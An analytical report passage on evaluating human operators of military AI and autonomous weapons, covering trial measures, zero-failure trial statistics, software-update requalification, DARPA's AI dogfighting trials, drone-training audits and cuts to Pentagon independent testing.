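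Testers need representative users. If the contractor's engineers operate an air-defence system during a trial, they may spot a misclassified airliner that ordinary operators might miss, because the engineers wrote the classifier. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), the operational setting for cybersecurity trials may include maintainers, help desks, training and procedures as well as operators. A trial of an air-defence system should probably include them too.

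The machine's mistakes also have to be realistic. Testers could replay recorded radar data with one airliner relabelled as a missile, then record several things:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of planted errors that the operator notices |
| Intervention time | Seconds from the error appearing to the cancel command taking effect |
| Correct override | Share of planted errors that the operator stops in time |
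| Wrongful override | Share of correct outputs that the operator rejects |
| Workload | Questionnaire, plus response time on a small side task |
| Trust | Questionnaire before and after the system's reliability changes |

Error detection and correct override should have separate rows because failures in each need different remedies. If operators notice 95% of errors but stop only 60% in time, a new alert will help little, and the force should look at the controls, the data link or the crew's authority to act.

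Surveys are often the only way to evaluate usability, workload, fatigue and frustration, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office independently checks whether weapons work before troops depend on them. The best-known workload questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. DOT&E's claim is fair for frustration, but testers can also check workload by asking the operator to acknowledge a light that comes on at random. If the responses slow from one second to four, operators have little attention to spare, regardless of their questionnaire answers.

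Technical scores are a poor substitute for these measures. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that a module or system's technical performance may not correlate directly with its operational performance. It recommends revising the measures as the system and its mission develop.

Simulation is more contested. DOT&E says live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible and wants to use validated models for the rest. Helmer and colleagues consider good models of human-machine teams highly desirable but "not currently achievable in any validated manner". A simulator with a real operator at the console avoids much of this problem, because the programmer does not have to decide in advance how often people make mistakes, as they would for a simulated operator.

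### How many trials are enough?

Suppose that operators stop every planted error in a test. Their true failure rate could still be above zero, because they might have been lucky. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

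p ≈ 3/n

It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. A demonstration with 20 trials and no failures is compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%.

If the test allows one failure, testers need many more trials, 473 in total, to support the same claim of a failure rate below 1%. They should choose the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials until the result looks good enough will pass some systems that should fail.

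These numbers are a serious problem for tests with people. Helmer and colleagues note that AI testing typically uses massive numbers of trials, while most systems might at best be tested with tens of human participants.

Testers can reduce the number of exercise trials they need by measuring the software's error rate and the operator's response to its errors separately. Suppose a force wants fewer than 0.2% of engagements to go wrong. Showing this with ordinary exercises would take about 1,500 trials with no failures. If engineers instead run the software on many thousands of recorded tracks and establish that it errs at most 2% of the time, the force can meet its target as long as operators miss no more than 10% of those errors. If thirty operators each face one planted error and all of them stop it, that is enough to support the 10% figure.

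This shortcut only works if the planted errors resemble real ones in kind and frequency. An operator who sees an error in every session will be on guard, unlike one who has watched the software perform perfectly for six months. Combining two 95% bounds also lowers the guaranteed confidence in the result to 90%.

### Why 300 trials by ten operators are not 300 independent trials

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. If ten operators do 30 trials each, the 300 trials provide less information than 300 independent ones would, because an operator who does well on one trial will probably do well on the next.

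Suppose, as an extreme case, that one operator in ten never recognises a particular decoy and the other nine always do. The failure rate across the force is 10%, but a random group of ten operators has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none who miss the decoy. The test would then produce 300 trials without a failure and appear to show a failure rate below 1%.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per operator and ρ is the correlation between results from the same operator. For ten operators with 30 clean trials each, the correction gives approximately:

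| Correlation (ρ) | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 122 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

When a test produces no failures to compare, testers have to estimate the correlation from earlier trials or make a cautious assumption.

Spreading the same 300 trials across 60 operators, with five trials each and a correlation of 0.1, lowers the bound from 3.8% to 1.4%. The same logic applies to scenarios. If all 60 operators see the same five attacks, the test may show that they can handle those five but provide little evidence about a sixth.

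### When the software changes

A test result applies to the software version the crew used. Suppose an air-defence program mislabels 200 of 10,000 recorded tracks. An update fixes 100 of these errors but introduces 50 new ones, so the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. A test of the software alone would show an improvement. But the crew has learned to watch for the old errors and may never have seen the new ones. If it catches 80% of the old kind and 20% of the new kind, the number of errors it misses rises from 40 to 60.

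The manual partly addresses this. Programmes must have a plan for monitoring changes that may require more testing, and testers must record how a system's performance has changed since earlier tests. These requirements cover the human-machine team in principle, but the manual gives no rule for when an operator's qualification expires.

Repeating all 300 trials after every update would be impractical. At 20 minutes each they take 100 hours, so a program with weekly updates would need more than 5,000 hours of trials a year. A faster method is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded tracks and look for differences. If no output, display or timing has changed, the operators' qualification probably remains valid. If some labels have changed, testers can build a short test from those tracks and give it to a sample of operators. A new display or a change to how the crew cancels a shot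 should require repeating the full qualification.

Boardman, a scientist at Britain's defence laboratory, told the Seoul session that systems may have to be retested quickly and in the theatre of operations. He also wanted testers to share their results with the systems' users. After an update, testers could give each crew one page with examples of what the new version gets wrong.

### Measuring pilots' trust in flight

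DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to measure pilots' trust in AI during flight. Its Air Combat Evolution programme aims to let pilots hand close-range dogfighting to an AI while they concentrate on the wider battle. In early flights, which DARPA described in 2021, a pilot sat in the rear cockpit of an L-29 jet trainer fitted with sensors that recorded the pilot's physiological responses. A safety pilot in front carried out manoeuvres generated by an algorithm, so the AI seemed to the pilot in the back to be flying the aircraft.

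This clever design lets researchers study pilots' reactions to an AI before it is safe to let one fly. But the readings are as ambiguous as other physiological measures of trust, because hard turns also raise a pilot's heart rate. Researchers would have to include some manoeuvres that a pilot should distrust and check whether the pilot objected to those in particular.

In simulated dogfights in August 2020, an AI agent made by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, with the advantage of perfect information about its opponent's position. DARPA later put AI agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported that the safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to switch the AI off during the dogfights, but it did not report who won.

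DARPA counted 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Even if all 21 had been flawless, they would only have shown a failure rate below about 13% per flight, and the software changes meant they did not all test the same system. The flights were an engineering success, but they don't establish how far a squadron's pilots should rely on the AI. The winning agent in 2020 was also trained by reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's test manual still excludes.

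### Robotic vehicles and uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Army had ordinary soldiers test robotic combat vehicles before deciding what to buy. In the summer of 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, controlled converted M113 armoured carriers from modified Bradley fighting vehicles. Each robot needed two people, one to drive it and one to operate its weapon and sensors. The Army followed this platoon-sized experiment with a company-sized one at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022.

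The Army hoped that better navigation software would eventually let one soldier control several vehicles. It started with two soldiers per vehicle, so moving to one soldier for two vehicles would quadruple each soldier's share of the work. This is a design goal for a later trial to test. Experiments like these are better at revealing awkward controls and poor radio links than at establishing a failure rate, because the vehicles are stand-ins and the designs are still changing.

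The US Air Force has taken a similar approach to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. In June 2025 it established an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out tactics, beginning with simulators. It also chose Beale Air Force Base in California for a unit that will keep the aircraft ready to deploy.

Members of an experimental unit can influence the design early, but they also get unusual amounts of practice and direct access to engineers. A squadron that receives the aircraft five years later will have neither advantage, so the Air Force should test that squadron's operators separately.

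### Learning from Ukrainian drone crews

In April and May 2026, about 3,500 American soldiers faced a force reinforced by Ukrainians in Combined Resolve, an exercise at the US Army's training centre in Hohenfels, Germany. The Ukrainian drone operators outperformed their American counterparts, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, a Homeland Security Newswire commentary. The commentary attributes this to practical knowledge that Ukrainian units gained in four and a half years of war and that training in the United States cannot reproduce.

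This is plausible, and it fits Bainbridge's argument about learning through practice, because Ukrainian operators get frequent feedback from an enemy who jams them and changes tactics. But this single exercise compared whole forces, so it can't separate operator skill from other advantages the Ukrainians may have had, such as better tactics, more suitable drones or a better understanding of when to hide. Many of the drones in this war also need a person to fly them, so the result is better evidence about piloting than about supervising autonomous systems.

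A follow-up could separate some of the causes. Similar American crews could be randomly split in half, with one half training under Ukrainian instructors for several weeks and the other taking the standard course. All the crews would then fly the same drones against the same jamming. If the Ukrainian-trained crews found more targets and made fewer misidentifications, the Army would have good reason to change the standard course.

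The Pentagon also uses competitions. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its 'Top Drone' competitions* that defence officials see them as a way to test new systems, share tactics and identify talent. They probably serve all three purposes well, but the operators who enter are likely to be among the keenest and best. If a winning team hits 90% of its targets, that is weak evidence of how well an average infantry platoon would perform.

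### Audits of training

A 2015 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that many military drone pilots had not completed their training. In a sample of seven Air Force units, an average of only 35% of pilots had completed the training for all their required missions. Army pilots in every focus group had trouble completing training in their units because other duties took up their time. Fox News' *US Army, Air Force need better drone training, report says* lists lawn care, janitorial work and guard duty among these duties. An Army review in March 2015 also found that most pilots in certain units did not complete fundamental training during the previous fiscal year.

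A course can teach operators the right things and still fail because their unit assigns them other work, such as mowing grass. A laboratory experiment would not have found this problem. The seven Air Force units were too few to represent the whole service, but the focus groups and the Army's own review pointed to a similar problem.

A later GAO report cites a 2015 Army review in which drone units had a higher mishap rate than units with other aircraft. Army officials said that training shortfalls had contributed, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

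There now also seems to be a shortage of trained people. The Army and Marine Corps each train "dozens" of drone operators a year but need thousands, according to Trent Emeneker, a former official quoted in Defense Daily's *Military Services Lag In Training Drone Operators, Former DIU Official Says*. Emeneker oversaw drone projects at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. He thinks the Pentagon concentrates too much on the product.

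His figures are rough, but purchases are certainly large. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the companies that did best in one competition. If each operator used 20 of them, the force would need 3,000 operators. Two services that each trained 50 a year would take 30 years to produce them. The services will presumably train people faster than that, but deliveries can easily outpace training.

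Audits have also found problems in the organisations in charge. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). UA.News' *GAO* reports that 29 of the 64 actions in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete as of April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing shortage and the council's lack of a charter, but officials did not expect to fill vacancies during a reorganisation.

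The Navy has been slow too. In June 2026, GAO released an unclassified version of a 2025 report on the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*). More than a year after the original recommendations, the Navy had not fully carried them out, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Navy Improve Drone Development Via Reorganization, Iterative Approach*.

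In a separate review of weapons testing, GAO called for involving testers in the plans for buying a weapon, testing repeatedly during development and collecting users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon accepted 7 of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted 5 and rejected one, which called for the Navy to write agreements on how users would give continuing feedback. Sailors on the McCain could have described the problems with their touch screens if they had been asked earlier.

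### Cuts to independent testing

The Pentagon's capacity to check weapons independently shrank in 2025. In May, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut staff and functions that the law did not require. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which cites GAO, DOT&E's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post therefore rose from about 2 to almost 6, although military staff and contractors also do some of the work.

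Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. A defence official said the office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff before the cuts. The civilian figure is lower than the one in Warren's letter, probably because it covers people in post, whereas the letter gives authorised positions.

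GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the consequences of the cuts at DOT&E, drawing on staffing data and interviews with officials between January and June 2026. GAO found that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight, and warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). One risk involves fast-track programmes, which bypass some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes.

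According to Legis1, a political news service which summarised the report, a stopped contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and remaining staff took over programmes outside their expertise. Four months before the cuts, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) noted that DOT&E had reported that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for technologies such as AI.

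None of this shows that a particular weapon reached troops with a hidden fault. The armed services still have their own test teams, and DOT&E argues that combining data from contractors, developers and operational testers will reduce duplication. That could work well for engines and radars, but it is less promising for operator proficiency because a contractor's bench test may not include any ordinary soldiers.

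Outsiders may also find it harder to follow the results. The Pentagon removed public links to DOT&E's annual reports and called this an operational security measure. POGO, a watchdog group, found the files still available on the same website and saved copies.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Autonomous Warfare Command will probably have more influence over American operators than any other organisation, but it does not exist yet. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also create a component command.

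The plan includes new career fields for people who work with robotic systems, and the memo gave Project Agincourt until 4 December to direct the services on them. This could address one of the problems GAO found in 2015, because a soldier whose official job is to operate autonomous systems has a better claim to practice time than one who does it alongside guard duty. The services still have to set a proficiency standard that defines what a qualified operator must be able to do.

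Hegseth also wants to change how the military tests equipment. Realistic exercises and, when possible, combat will help decide which systems to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Operators and engineers will work together in short development cycles, which is a sensible response to complaints that users see a system too late to change it.

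Combat is the most realistic test available, but mistakes are hard to measure there. No one can safely introduce a test error into a real attack, and the crew may never learn that the vehicle they destroyed was an ambulance. Units also tend to use a weapon where they expect it to succeed. If a drone hits 80% of its targets in combat, commanders would need to know which targets its operators declined to attack before comparing it with another drone. Exercises should therefore come first, and combat records can then show where the exercises were unrealistic.

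### Faster approval and the time that training takes

Counter-drone weapons will test whether the Pentagon can deliver systems quickly and still have competent operators. Under Hegseth's September memorandum, a delivery counts as a success only if trained people can use the system lawfully and safely, but the memorandum also puts heavy pressure on officials to approve requests. Any rejection needs a signed explanation, and a requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify the secretary's front office, ExecutiveGov reports. Under the corrected version of 5 November, officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent.

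Hegseth is right that delay is a risk. A base without a working defence can lose aircraft and people to cheap drones, and by the time a two-year test ends, the threat it covers may no longer exist. But an untrained operator could disrupt a passing medical helicopter with a jammer, and an interceptor could drop debris on a nearby town. If the department records every delay, it should also record every mistake that follows a quick approval, so that its files show the harm from haste as well as from caution.

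Three hundred 20-minute operator trials in a simulator would take about 12 eight-hour days on one console, or just over three on four. The tests would fit easily within the memorandum's 30-day limit if the simulator and trained operators were available. Finding 60 trained operators is likely to be harder than finding the consoles, and a senior official's approval would not make that faster.

The memorandum's interim approvals are a reasonable compromise. An approver could let 12 qualified operators use a new jammer at one remote base for 90 days, with a written record of every alert they accepted or rejected. A base near an airport would wait for the results, and more operators could complete their training in the meantime. The approver could then extend the approval if the crews stopped enough planted errors.
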